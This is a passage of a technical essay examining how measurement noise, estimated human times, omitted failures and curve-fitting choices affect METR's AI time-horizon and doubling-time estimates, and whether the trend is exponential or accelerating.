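METR fits its curve as if every human time were exact, but many are estimates. According to Fithian and Nguyen, 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, or about 66, have no usable timed success, so METR uses an expert's estimate. When METR introduced TH1.1, only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times, one fewer than in TH1. More than four-fifths of these long tasks therefore have estimated times, compared with about a fifth of the others.

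When nobody attempted a task or nobody succeeded at it, METR uses a researcher's estimate of how long the work would take. The researcher sometimes consults an expert first. For some tasks, METR instead uses the time from a quality check, a trial run to make sure the task works.

The measured times also come from few people. METR typically has about four attempts per task, and around half of the attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench failed, which leaves about two completion times per task to average.

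### How far off the times are

In its March 2026 note, METR estimated the size of the errors in timed attempts and in researchers' estimates. For timed attempts, it measured how much people's times differed on tasks that several people had completed. For estimates, it compared researchers' estimates, made before anyone had completed the task, with the measured times. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the true human time, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. The true time is the geometric mean METR would get if it timed a very large number of similar people.

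METR describes these errors with a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve. For a task with n successful attempts, the logarithm of the recorded time divided by the true time has a mean of zero and a variance of

0.78² / n

For an estimated time the variance is 1.05². The table converts these numbers into ratios.

| Source of the human time | Standard deviation of the log error | Typical error | 80% of times within |
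|---|---|---|---|
| One successful attempt | 0.78 | factor of 2.2 | factor of 2.7 |
| Two successful attempts | 0.55 | factor of 1.7 | factor of 2.0 |
| Four successful attempts | 0.39 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.6 |
| Expert estimate | 1.05 | factor of 2.9 | factor of 3.8 |

Averaging completion times reduces the error because slow and fast people partly cancel each other out. The standard deviation of the average falls with the square root of the number of successful attempts, so halving it takes four times as many. Even a single timed success is better than an expert estimate.

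The figure for estimates may be too optimistic. METR could check estimates only on tasks that someone had completed, but it needs them for tasks that nobody completed or tried. In a comment on *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Barry recalled hearing that only 60% of estimates for some tasks were within a factor of three of the measured times, compared with the roughly 70% implied by METR's distribution. Barry was surprised that critics of task horizons paid so little attention to estimated times, since the problem will grow as tasks get longer and harder to time.

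### Why noise lengthens the longest horizons

Random errors in the human times mostly cancel for mid-length tasks, because METR overestimates some and underestimates others. They don't cancel among the tasks with the longest recorded times, since a task can be in that group either because it takes very long or because METR overestimated its time.

Suppose a suite has 24 tasks that truly take 15 minutes, 24 that take one hour, 24 that take four hours and 12 that take 16 hours. At each length, half of the recorded times are right, a quarter are four times too long and a quarter are four times too short, which makes them about as noisy as METR's expert estimates. The AI model has a true 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope of 1.

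| Human time | True success rate at this length | Success rate on tasks recorded at this length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 85% |
| 4 hours | 67% | 68% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 11% | 33% |

Six of the 12 tasks recorded as taking 16 hours really take four hours. The suite has no 64-hour tasks that could be wrongly recorded as 16 hours, so there are no opposite errors to offset these. The AI model passes half of the tasks recorded as 16 hours, so its 50% horizon appears to be 16 hours, twice the true figure.

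Noise flattens the whole curve, which lengthens a strong AI model's 50% horizon but shortens its 80% horizon. Some tasks recorded at one hour really take 15 minutes, but these can raise the success rate only a little, because the AI model already passes 89% of true one-hour tasks. Others really take four hours, and these lower it by more. The 80% horizon therefore falls from two hours to about 1.7.

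For an AI model with a 50% horizon of half an hour, the errors around that length would go in both directions and largely cancel, so the horizon would be about right but the slope would be too shallow. The example exaggerates the distortion in METR's suite, where people have timed most of the shorter tasks. But for the strongest AI models, the relevant tasks are the long ones. Cotra noted that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. If several of those tasks would really take a person three or four hours, the result is less impressive than it seems.

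### Capping the long tasks

METR first tried a simple correction, lowering every human time above eight hours to eight hours and refitting the curves. This reduced the 50% horizons of recent AI models by 10 to 15%, with smaller changes for older models and for 80% horizons.

Lowering human times would shorten horizons even if the original times were right, so shorter horizons aren't evidence that the original times were too long. METR found it more informative that some horizons stayed above eight hours. The cap removes large overestimates for the longest tasks, such as recording a ten-hour task at 28 hours, so they can't be the main reason those horizons exceed eight hours.

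The cap doesn't correct errors in recorded times below eight hours, though. If METR recorded a two-hour task at six hours, it stays at six, and if METR recorded it at 12, the capped time is still four times too long. The cap also shortens tasks that really take 20 hours, and METR thought several tasks truly take at least eight. The 10 to 15% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of noise.

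### Adding noise in order to remove it

METR's other correction, called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), uses the fact that noise is easy to add even though nobody can remove it. METR took the recorded human times, added random errors of the kind it had measured, and refitted the curves. It did this 200 times at each of several noise levels, and left the few-second SWAA tasks unchanged. Then it fitted an equation to the results:

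horizon with added noise / measured horizon = e^(cλ)

Here λ is the variance of the added noise as a multiple of the noise variance already in the data, and c is a number that METR estimates for each AI model. Setting λ to 1 doubles the noise variance, and setting it to −1 would in theory remove the noise, so the corrected horizon is the measured one multiplied by e^(−c).

Adding noise equal to that already in the human completion times lengthened Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by an average of about 57%. Dividing by the same factor to correct for the existing noise reduces the horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. This correction had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, as one would expect if the problem is confined to the suite's longest tasks.

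The range around the 36% is wide. When METR added this amount of noise to Opus 4.6's data, the middle 95% of results ran from no change to a 150% increase in the horizon, depending on which tasks got which errors. The real human times contain one such set of errors, and nobody knows how much it changed the horizon. If it lengthened the horizon by 150%, the true horizon would be 60% shorter than the measured one, so METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

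SIMEX also requires METR to know how much noise there is, and to assume that the relationship measured while adding noise still holds when noise is removed. Neither is certain. SIMEX gives a reasonable idea of the direction and rough size of the error, but its estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes is not reliable to the minute, and neither was the earlier 11 hours 59 minutes.

The correction also brings different curves closer together. These are METR's corrected horizons for Opus 4.6:

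| Curve | Corrected 50% horizon | Change | Corrected 80% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (METR's standard) | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 76 minutes | +9% |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 85 minutes | +11% |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 74 minutes | +9% |
| Logistic, common slope | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 90 minutes | −6% |

Before the correction, the 50% horizons in this group ranged from 8.4 to 12 hours. The common-slope horizon was already the shortest, and the correction hardly changes it, probably because noise lengthens Opus 4.6's horizon mainly by flattening the model's individual slope, which a common slope prevents. Using a common slope and correcting for noise therefore largely fix the same distortion, so taking 30% off the horizon for the slope and another 36% for the noise would correct for much of it twice.

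METR suggested an increase of perhaps 20% in 80% horizons across recent AI models, but found it hard to rule out anything from zero to 50%. The increase for Opus 4.6 is smaller, and with a common slope it becomes a decrease.

### What the failed attempts add

The noise corrections assume that the recorded times are right on average, but those times may be too short because METR leaves out people who failed the task.

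Suppose three people attempt a task. One finishes in two hours, another in three, and the third gives up after six. METR would record the geometric mean of the two successful times, about 2.4 hours. But the third person's attempt is evidence that the task can take more than six hours. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can use that evidence even though the third person never finished. If people's times vary as much as METR estimates, the most likely human time for this task is then about 3.9 hours.

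On November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data with failed attempts included, and horizons rose by 28 to 47%. METR had acknowledged in January that survival analysis would increase its estimates of task length. It left failures out on the grounds that many had nothing to do with a task's length. That is a fair objection to the size of the increase. If the third person in the example had misread the instructions, six hours of work on the wrong problem would be little evidence of how long the right one takes. It is a less convincing reason to ignore every failure, since at least some people must have failed because the task was too long or too hard for them. The true increase is probably between zero and ErnestScribbler's figures.

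Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons and correcting for noise lowers them, because the two corrections address different errors. Leaving out failures makes human times too short across much of the suite, which shortens the horizons of weak and strong AI models alike. Noise scatters the times in both directions, and lengthens 50% horizons only where the suite has too few longer tasks. AI models with horizons close to the longest tasks are therefore subject to both errors, while those with horizons in the middle of the suite are subject mainly to the omission of failures.

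For Opus 4.6, the two corrections may nearly cancel out. Reducing 12 hours by 36% and then raising the result by 28 to 47% gives about 10 to 11 hours. This calculation is rough because the corrections could interact. For instance, if nobody finished a task that METR estimated at 16 hours, those failures are evidence that the estimate was not too long, which weakens the argument for lowering it. Noise hardly affects o3's two-hour horizon, so only the increase applies, and the horizon becomes roughly two and a half to three hours. Opus 4.6's horizon would then be about four times as long as o3's, instead of six times.

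### Errors that all the tasks share

Moss warned that treating human times as known made the confidence intervals too narrow and that this "could be a big deal". If the errors are independent, the effect is fairly small. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them widens the intervals by 14%, so an interval that extended a factor of 2 each way would extend a factor of about 2.2.

Errors that affect every task in the same direction matter more, because they don't average out. A shared error as large as the typical difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.2, based on METR's figure of 0.78 for the variation between single attempts. This is close to ErnestScribbler's 2.3.

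An error of that size could arise if METR's baseliners as a group were unusually slow or fast. They are outsiders to each project, and METR expects that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Whether this difference counts as an error depends on whose working time the horizon is supposed to represent. A two-hour horizon based on the baseliners' times might be one hour if based on the times of an AI company's own engineers, and both would be correct. But a forecaster who wants to know when AI could replace those engineers should use the one-hour figure.

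### Errors that grow with the length of the task

Errors shared by all the human times cancel in the trend, and METR found that adding independent noise to those times barely changed its original results. As one would expect from this, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations.

METR argued that even errors correlated with task length would have little effect on the doubling time over the whole period, because its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in human time. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or about 13.2 doublings. If METR had recorded the longest tasks at twice their true length and the shortest ones correctly, the true number of doublings would be 12.2, and the doubling time would be only 8% longer.

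The same error is serious over shorter periods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of one hour on TH1.1, came out about nine months before Opus 4.5. The horizon doubled 2.4 times between the two models, or once every 3.7 months. If tasks recorded at about five hours really take half as long, and the one-hour times are right, it doubled only 1.4 times, or once every 6.4 months. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, raised this problem. For most of the longer tasks, no successful human attempt was timed, so a consistent mistake in estimating how long they take could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

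The recorded times could instead be too short if, as ErnestScribbler suspected, stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks. A strong programmer might finish in five hours a task that would take a typical baseliner ten. If this happened on the long tasks but not on the one-hour ones, the horizon doubled 3.4 times in those nine months, or once every 2.6 months.

This could happen even if METR didn't assign its best people to the hardest tasks, because strong baseliners are more likely than weak ones to finish a very hard task, and METR counts only those who finish. Including failed attempts should correct part of this bias. It can't correct for differences in who attempted which tasks, because that requires knowing how the same people did on other tasks. For example, a person who was twice as fast as others on one-hour tasks would probably also have been faster than average on an eight-hour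 one. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to test this.

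## Estimating the doubling time from a small number of AI models

METR obtains the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the horizons of successive AI models. The vertical axis is the logarithm of the horizon. The horizontal axis is the release date, which Kwa and colleagues defined as the day the developer first announced the AI model publicly. With base-2 logarithms, the line is

log₂ h = a + b × x

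Here h is the horizon, x is the release date in months, a sets the height of the line, and b is the growth rate in doublings per month. The doubling time is 1/b, so a growth rate of 0.25 means a doubling time of four months. METR uses ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. If y stands for log₂ h, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of x and y, the growth rate is

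b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

and its standard error is

s / √Σ(x − x̄)²

where s is the scatter, the typical distance between a horizon and the line, in doublings. The estimate becomes more precise if the horizons lie closer to the line, if there are more of them, or if the release dates are further apart.

### Six AI models in a year, or eighteen in three

Suppose horizons double every four months with a scatter of half a doubling, so that a typical AI model is about 41% above the trend line or 29% below it. Errors in the horizon estimates could produce this much scatter on their own, since a 95% interval that extends a factor of two each way corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling.

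If six AI models come out at equal intervals over 12 months, the sum of squared date differences is 100.8, its square root is about 10, and the standard error is 0.05 doublings per month. With only six points, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way. The growth rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.39, and the doubling time anywhere from 2.6 to 9 months. The same calculation for other cases gives:

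| AI models | Period | 95% interval for a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 months | 2.6 to 9.0 months |
| 18 | 12 months | 3.1 to 5.5 months |
| 6 | 36 months | 3.4 to 4.9 months |
| 18 | 36 months | 3.7 to 4.4 months |

The intervals extend further above the estimates than below them because the doubling time is one divided by the growth rate. As the lower bound on the growth rate approaches zero, the upper bound on the doubling time grows without limit.

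A longer period improves the estimate more than a larger number of AI models does. Six AI models spread over three years give a narrower interval than eighteen in one year, because tripling the period triples every date difference. But the fitted line assumes a constant growth rate, which is less likely to hold over three years than over one.

Kwa and colleagues first estimated the trend using only AI models from 2023 onwards and tasks of a minute or more. The doubling time was about six months, but the error bars were very wide, and restricting the data to 2024 cut it to about three months. They then wrote the SWAA tasks, which take only a few seconds, to extend the trend back to GPT-2 in 2019.

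The longer line depends heavily on its oldest points. GPT-2 came out four years before GPT-4, and it accounts for nearly half of the sum of squared date differences in the original trend. METR considered it unimportant whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, since the trend would be similar. The formula above gives a doubling time of roughly 185 days for half a second and 215 days for three seconds, compared with the published 207. A sixfold difference in this one horizon therefore changes the doubling time by about 30 days, which is modest but not negligible.

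Actual scatter can also be larger than half a doubling. Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, refitted the results of 18 AI models released between March 2023 and December 2025. With METR's logistic curve, the doubling time was 121 days and the line had an R² of 0.916. For a straight line through n points, the standard error as a share of the growth rate is

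√((1/R² − 1) / (n − 2))

which is 7.6% here. The 95% interval for the doubling time is then about 104 to 144 days. Working back from the release dates, the scatter is about three quarters of a doubling. Six AI models in a single year with that much scatter would give an interval from 2.2 months to nearly two years.

### Errors that cancel and errors that tilt the line

If every horizon is too long by the same factor, every y is too large by the same amount, and so is the average ȳ. So y − ȳ doesn't change, and neither does the growth rate.

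A measurement error that grows with ability biases the estimated doubling time. Suppose that each time the true horizon doubles, the error inflates the measured horizon by a further 10%. The measured horizon then grows by a factor of 2.2 for each true doubling, and a true doubling time of four months would be estimated as about three and a half. Testing more AI models would not reveal the problem, because the inflated horizons would fit the wrong trend as closely as accurate ones would fit the right one.

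Kwa and colleagues tried their method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to public software projects. Annotators had estimated how long each repair would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the project. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks that the annotators had estimated at less than 15 minutes. On two tasks from the one-to-four-hour category, the contractors took between two and three hours, in line with the estimates.

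These errors shortened the horizons of weak AI models much more than those of strong ones:

| AI model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 18 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

In the nine months from Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified. A fit to the full set of AI models gave a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for AI models from 2024. The tasks also differ, so the human times may not explain the whole gap.

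The scoring method can also change the slope of the trend line. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead of marking each run as a pass or a fail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two. They thought the resulting growth rate was probably too high, because longer tasks are more likely to have graded scores, so partial credit helps strong AI models most. METR's regularization mistake also made the line steeper, but it raised the newest end by only about a third of a doubling.

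### Choosing where the line starts

METR's estimates of the doubling time depend strongly on which years of data they cover. The first three rows below come from METR's January 2026 update, and the last comes from Kinniment and colleagues.

| Trend | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| AI models since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) |
| AI models since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| AI models since 2024 | 89 days |
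| November 2026 update | about 110 days, or 3.6 months |

The interval for the trend since 2019 comes from the original suite, TH1. METR also fitted a line that combined TH1 and TH1.1 and got the same doubling time, but it published no interval for that line or for the trend since 2024. The trend since 2023 uses TH1.1, which gave a doubling time a fifth shorter than TH1 did.

The November figure is shorter than the doubling time since 2023 and longer than the one since 2024. Neither comparison shows that progress sped up or slowed down, because the tasks changed and the earlier doubling times are themselves uncertain.

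A later start date can make the trend more relevant to current progress, but it leaves fewer AI models and a shorter period. If a forecaster looks at the chart and starts the line where the points seem to turn upwards, chance variation in the horizons affects which models are included. The calculated interval is then too narrow, because the standard error formula applies only when the models are chosen without regard to their horizons.

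Suppose that horizons double every four months, and that six AI models come out each year with a scatter of half a doubling around that trend. In any one year, chance would make the doubling time look like three months or less about 5% of the time. Someone who looked at five separate years and reported the fastest would get a doubling time that short about 21% of the time. In practice, forecasters choose between start dates whose periods overlap, so the effect is usually smaller, but it always shifts the estimate toward whatever they were looking for.

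Gulyas's published horizons show how unstable short trends can be. They come from a flexible curve described below, which gives a doubling time of 130 days for all 18 AI models. Applying the regression formulas to later start dates gives:

| AI models released since | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval from the scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 18 | 130 days | 106 to 167 days |
| January 2024 | 16 | 117 days | 94 to 158 days |
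| January 2025 | 9 | about 180 days | about 100 to 700 days |

Leaving out one AI model, GPT-5.2, lengthens the estimated doubling time for 2025 from about 180 days to about 250, but changes the estimate from the 18-model trend by only three days.

Other estimates for single years disagree just as much. For 2024, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about three months in their early work and 143 days with the full original suite, while the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated about 185 days in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). For 2025, his August estimate was about 135 days. The blog post *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January 2026 update, gave about three months for the AI models of 2025 and four months for those of 2024 and 2025 together. These estimates used different tasks, AI models and cut-off dates, so they do not all contradict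 one another, but none of them reliably measures one year's progress.

There are two better reasons to start the line in 2024. One is that the date was proposed before much of the data existed. Kwa and colleagues had suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024, and o3 lay further above their long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Every AI model released after that suggestion is new evidence, because nobody could have used its horizon to choose the date. *METR Time Horizons* called the original suggestion speculative, since it rested on six data points, and described the January 2026 update as confirming it. The update added new AI models but kept many of the old tasks and AI models, so it was only partly a new test.

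The other reason comes from outside METR's data. The research group Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Their arrival plausibly explains the start date, although Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's suites consist mainly of tasks that a program can check, so the two sources could share the same bias.

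### Which AI models to include, and when to date them

METR fits its main trend only to the record-setting frontier models. A trend fitted to every AI model would also depend on how often companies release small, cheap models that are not meant to set records. If such releases became more common, the average horizon would grow more slowly even if the best models improved as fast as before.

In Gulyas's table, 12 of the 18 AI models set a task-horizon record when they came out. A line through those 12 gives a doubling time of about 142 days, compared with 130 for all 18. The doubling time is longer mainly because the 12 exclude Claude 3 Opus and the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose horizons were shorter than that of the first GPT-4. Leaving them out raises the early part of the line, which makes it less steep.

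Counting only record-holders also favours lucky measurements. If two AI models are equally good but the suite happens to favour one of them, that one is more likely to count as frontier. This makes the estimated horizons of frontier models too long, and the error probably grows over time because measurements near the top of the suite's range are less precise. If it does grow, the estimated doubling time will be too short.

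METR warns on its web page that the page is not a complete record of the most capable AI models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a horizon. METR publishes a horizon once the AI model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. Such an estimate is harder to get for AI models that are too strong for the task suite, so the missing models may not be a random sample.

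**Long horizons.** Dropping AI models because of their measured horizons biases the line, even if the cutoff is 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considered measurements on TH1.1 unreliable. Suppose three AI models come out together, all with true horizons of 16 hours but measured horizons of 11, 16 and 23 hours. Dropping the highest leaves an average that is a quarter of a doubling too low, which makes growth look slower. It would be better to end the line at a date chosen in advance, or to record each of the longest horizons as "at least 16 hours" and use a method that allows for such limits.

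**Release dates.** An AI model has its abilities when training ends, some time before its release to users. If this delay were the same for every model, using training dates instead of release dates would shift the trend line earlier without changing the doubling time. If the delay shrank from seven months to one over a three-year series of releases, the training dates would span 42 months instead of 36, and nine doublings would take 4.7 months each instead of four. Kwa and colleagues included estimated training dates among their robustness checks and found that the checks as a whole largely left their results unaffected.

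METR's trend line since 2019 uses horizons from the TH1 task suite for the oldest AI models and from TH1.1 for the rest. The doubling time hardly changed when METR switched suites, because lower horizons for GPT-4 made growth look slower before 2023 and higher horizons for recent models made it look faster afterwards. The combined points fit a straight line slightly less well than before.

Switching task suites can bias a short trend more than a long one. If a new suite lengthens every measured horizon by half a doubling and METR switches to it halfway through, a true doubling time of four months looks like 3.7 months for 18 AI models over three years, and 3.3 months for six over one year. The regression can estimate the jump along with the growth rate, but this takes a lot of data. If no AI model is measured on both suites, estimating the jump widens the interval for the 18 AI models from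 3.7–4.4 months to 3.4–4.9 months. The interval for the six would widen enough to include zero growth. Measuring several AI models on both suites avoids most of this widening.

### What each interval covers

The interval for METR's original doubling time, 166 to 240 days, came from the hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws tasks and runs but always uses the same AI models. The standard error formula uses the scatter of the AI models around the trend line. The two methods can give intervals of similar width even though they don't reflect all the same sources of error.

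There are two ways to redraw the tasks, and METR's software does it separately for each AI model. An interval for the doubling time then comes from taking one redrawn horizon per AI model, fitting a line, recording its doubling time and repeating this thousands of times. In any one round, GPT-5 might get an easy set of tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 a hard one, which could not happen in a real test where both attempt the same suite.

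Joint resampling draws one suite per round and uses it for every AI model. Errors common to all the AI models then cancel, but the resulting interval isn't always narrower, because some suites favour strong AI models over weak ones. For example, a suite with unusually easy long tasks lengthens the horizons of the newest AI models but barely affects GPT-4's, because GPT-4 fails long tasks anyway.

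An example with six AI models in a year shows both possibilities. The intervals below include only errors from the choice of tasks, with an assumed standard error of half a doubling for each horizon.

| Method | How the errors are related | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate redraws | Unrelated by construction | 2.9 to 6.6 months |
| Joint redraws | Correlation of 0.38 between every pair | 3.1 to 5.8 months |
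| Joint redraws | Correlation falls steadily from 0.8 for neighbours to zero between the weakest and strongest | 2.7 to 7.6 months |

Kwa and colleagues found the correlation of 0.38 between AI models' success rates after adjusting for task length. In the last row, AI models of similar ability have similar errors, so a redraw can raise the upper end of the line without moving the lower end. Separate redraws don't capture this effect because errors in neighbouring horizons then mostly average out.

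The change from TH1 to TH1.1 resembled the last row because horizons fell for the weakest AI models and rose for the strongest. METR's published interval might therefore be too narrow for short trends, even though it ignores the part of the error that all AI models share. Only joint resampling of METR's data could show which effect is larger.

Resampling the AI models keeps their measured horizons fixed but draws a new set of models each round, so some appear more than once and others drop out. Each round fits a new trend line, and the resulting interval shows how much the doubling time depends on which AI models companies happened to release and METR happened to test. The interval also reflects measurement errors that affect one AI model at a time, because these add to the scatter around the line, but it misses any error that changes the slope of the whole line, because that error is present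 in every round.

This method also works poorly with few AI models. A redraw of six contains only four different ones on average, and about one redraw in eleven leaves out both the first and the last, which largely determine the estimated growth rate. Both the redraws and the standard error formula also treat the AI models as unrelated, although developers often build one on another. If Claude Opus 4 is above the trend line, Claude Opus 4.1 probably is too, so the second adds less information than an unrelated model would.

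Kwa and colleagues resampled tasks, runs and AI models in separate analyses to estimate the uncertainty in their extrapolated date. Adding the resulting uncertainties together would count some error twice, because errors from the choice of tasks also contribute to the scatter of the AI models. A more complete calculation would resample the task suite and the AI models together in each round and avoid this double counting. None of these methods accounts for a consistent error in the human times for long tasks, a start date chosen with hindsight, or a future change in the growth rate.

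### Refitting with other curves

Several people have replaced METR's logistic curve and refitted the trend. Gulyas used isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps and assumes only that the success rate never rises as tasks get longer. On results left out of the fit, its average squared error was 8% lower than the logistic curve's.

The steps make the 50% horizon jumpy, because a small change in the data can move the crossing point from one step to the next. Gulyas therefore redrew the data many times and took the crossing point of the median curve. A second measure, called G[T], avoids a single crossing point by averaging over the whole curve. These are the doubling times:

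| Measure | Logistic curve | Isotonic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 121 days | 130 days |
| 80% horizon | 121 days | 111 days |
| G[T] | 128 days | 130 days |

All six doubling times are within about 10 days of four months. The differences between them are smaller than the uncertainty from the scatter alone, so they give no reason to prefer one curve for estimating the trend. A curve that predicts individual results better can still produce horizons that follow a straight line less closely. For the 50% horizon, the isotonic curve had an R² of 0.852, compared with 0.916 for the logistic curve.

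Moss estimated task difficulty, model ability and the trend in a single calculation. Assuming steady exponential growth, Moss found a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. This is almost the same as METR's estimate of 131 days since 2023, and the two intervals have similar widths. A single calculation can include uncertainty about task difficulty in the trend estimate, which METR's two-stage method does only through resampling. Moss's interval doesn't account for errors in the human times, but ErnestScribbler found that these have little effect on the doubling time.

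Fithian and Nguyen did not challenge the exponential growth. They pointed out that fitting the horizons does not use release dates, so the fits cannot have forced the horizons to grow exponentially. A doubling time near four months for 2023 to 2025 is therefore not a product of the logistic curve. But all these refits use METR's tasks and recorded human times, so an error in those that grows with task length would affect them all in much the same way.

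## Whether the trend is exponential or accelerating

A single doubling time describes the trend only if growth is exponential. Other curves fit the measured horizons almost as well as an exponential does, but extrapolate to very different dates. In the formulas below, h is the horizon of the leading AI models, x is the number of months since the first measurement, and the other letters are constants.

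In exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long:

log₂ h = a + b × x

If the trend has a break, the growth rate changes from b to b + d in month x₀:

log₂ h = a + b × x + d × max(0, x − x₀)

In superexponential growth, the doublings get shorter. If the first takes D months and each later one takes a fraction q of the time of the one before, the formula is

log₂ h = a + ln(1 − x/T) / ln q, with T = D / (1 − q)

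Infinitely many of these doublings take only T months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in month T. A gentler superexponential curve adds a term c × x² to the exponential formula and never becomes infinite.

Growth can also level off at a ceiling L, with the horizon reaching half the ceiling in month m:

h = L / (1 + 2^(b(m − x)))

Suppose the horizon starts at four minutes and doubles every four months for three years. The table compares this exponential with three other curves that stay close to it over those years.

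| Curve | Start | Month 18 | Month 36 | Month 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 minutes | 1.5 hours | 34 hours | 13 working months |
| Break in month 18, from 5 months per doubling to 3.3 | 5.5 minutes | 1.1 hours | 47 hours | 3.4 working years |
| Superexponential, each doubling 5% shorter | 4.8 minutes | 1.3 hours | 41 hours | 17 working years |
| Levelling off at 64 hours | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 hours | 26 hours | 63 hours |

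For the first three years, the other curves stay between 27% below the exponential and 37% above it. Individual AI models typically lie at least that far from the trend line, so it would be hard to tell from their horizons which curve is right. Two years later, the highest curve is more than 500 times as high as the lowest. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the curve could stay within about half a doubling of the exponential for three years, but the horizon would become infinite before the end of the fifth year.

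### METR's comparison in 2025

Kwa and colleagues fitted three curves to the horizons of 12 frontier AI models released between 2019 and 2025. The exponential fitted very well, with an R² of at least 0.96. The linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly.

This comparison rules out only extreme alternatives, such as the simplest hyperbola, in which the horizon is inversely proportional to the time left before the date when it becomes infinite. o3's horizon was about 3,300 times GPT-2's, so the time left would have had to shrink by a factor of about 3,300 between their releases. The releases were about six years apart, so the horizon would have become infinite within a day of o3's release.

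Milder acceleration could easily go unnoticed. A straight line through nine doublings, each exactly 10% shorter than the last, has an R² of 0.98.

Kwa and colleagues considered more flexible curves but thought that 12 AI models were too few to fit them without overfitting. One was the double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. It includes the ordinary exponential as a limiting case, so it would fit at least as well even if progress were not accelerating.

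They didn't fit a levelling-off curve because its early part looks very similar to an exponential. Without any sign of a plateau, they thought it essentially impossible to predict whether or when horizons would level off, or for how long. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it isn't evidence against one.

### Moss's four trajectories

In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss used the item-response model described earlier to compare four curves for how ability grows over time. With the linear curve, ability grows steadily and the horizon grows exponentially. With the quadratic curve, the horizon grows faster than exponentially. With the power law, it can grow faster or slower than exponentially, and with the saturating curve, ability levels off.

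Moss scored each by how well it predicted results left out of the fit. On TH1.1, the scores differed by at most about six points on a log-likelihood scale, too little, in Moss's view, to choose between them. The table gives Moss's mean crossing dates for the 50% horizon, with 95% intervals. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures forecast of when AI could automate coding.

| Trajectory | One month | 125 years |
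|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic trajectories are ten months apart at the lower threshold and more than two and a half years apart at the higher one. Each trajectory's intervals don't include uncertainty about which trajectory is right.

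The one-month dates also look late, probably because Moss's month is a calendar month of about 720 hours. Counting back from 720 hours in September 2028 at Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months gives a horizon of about three hours in November 2025, which is plausible. Starting from a working month of 167 hours gives only 42 minutes, but Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of more than five hours. If Moss does use a calendar month, the linear trajectory reaches 167 hours around the end of 2027.

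Moss's scores are a weak test of the trajectories. When one result is missing, the AI model's other results still show how capable it is, so the trajectory has little influence on the prediction. A harder test would leave out all the newest AI models and predict their abilities from the older ones.

Kwa suggested in the comments that a linear trajectory, or a power law that bends only slightly upwards, would fit the horizons since 2019 better. Moss then added the older results, and the trajectories' scores were even closer, within about three points of each other. Including the AI models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a visible kink in the data that no smooth trajectory fit well. A trajectory with a break might have fit better, but Moss did not try one because the calculations took too long.

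The fitted power law bent upwards, which is some evidence against a steady slowdown. The data gave almost no evidence about a singularity. When Moss fitted a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, the estimated date hardly differed from what Moss had assumed beforehand.

### The break in 2024

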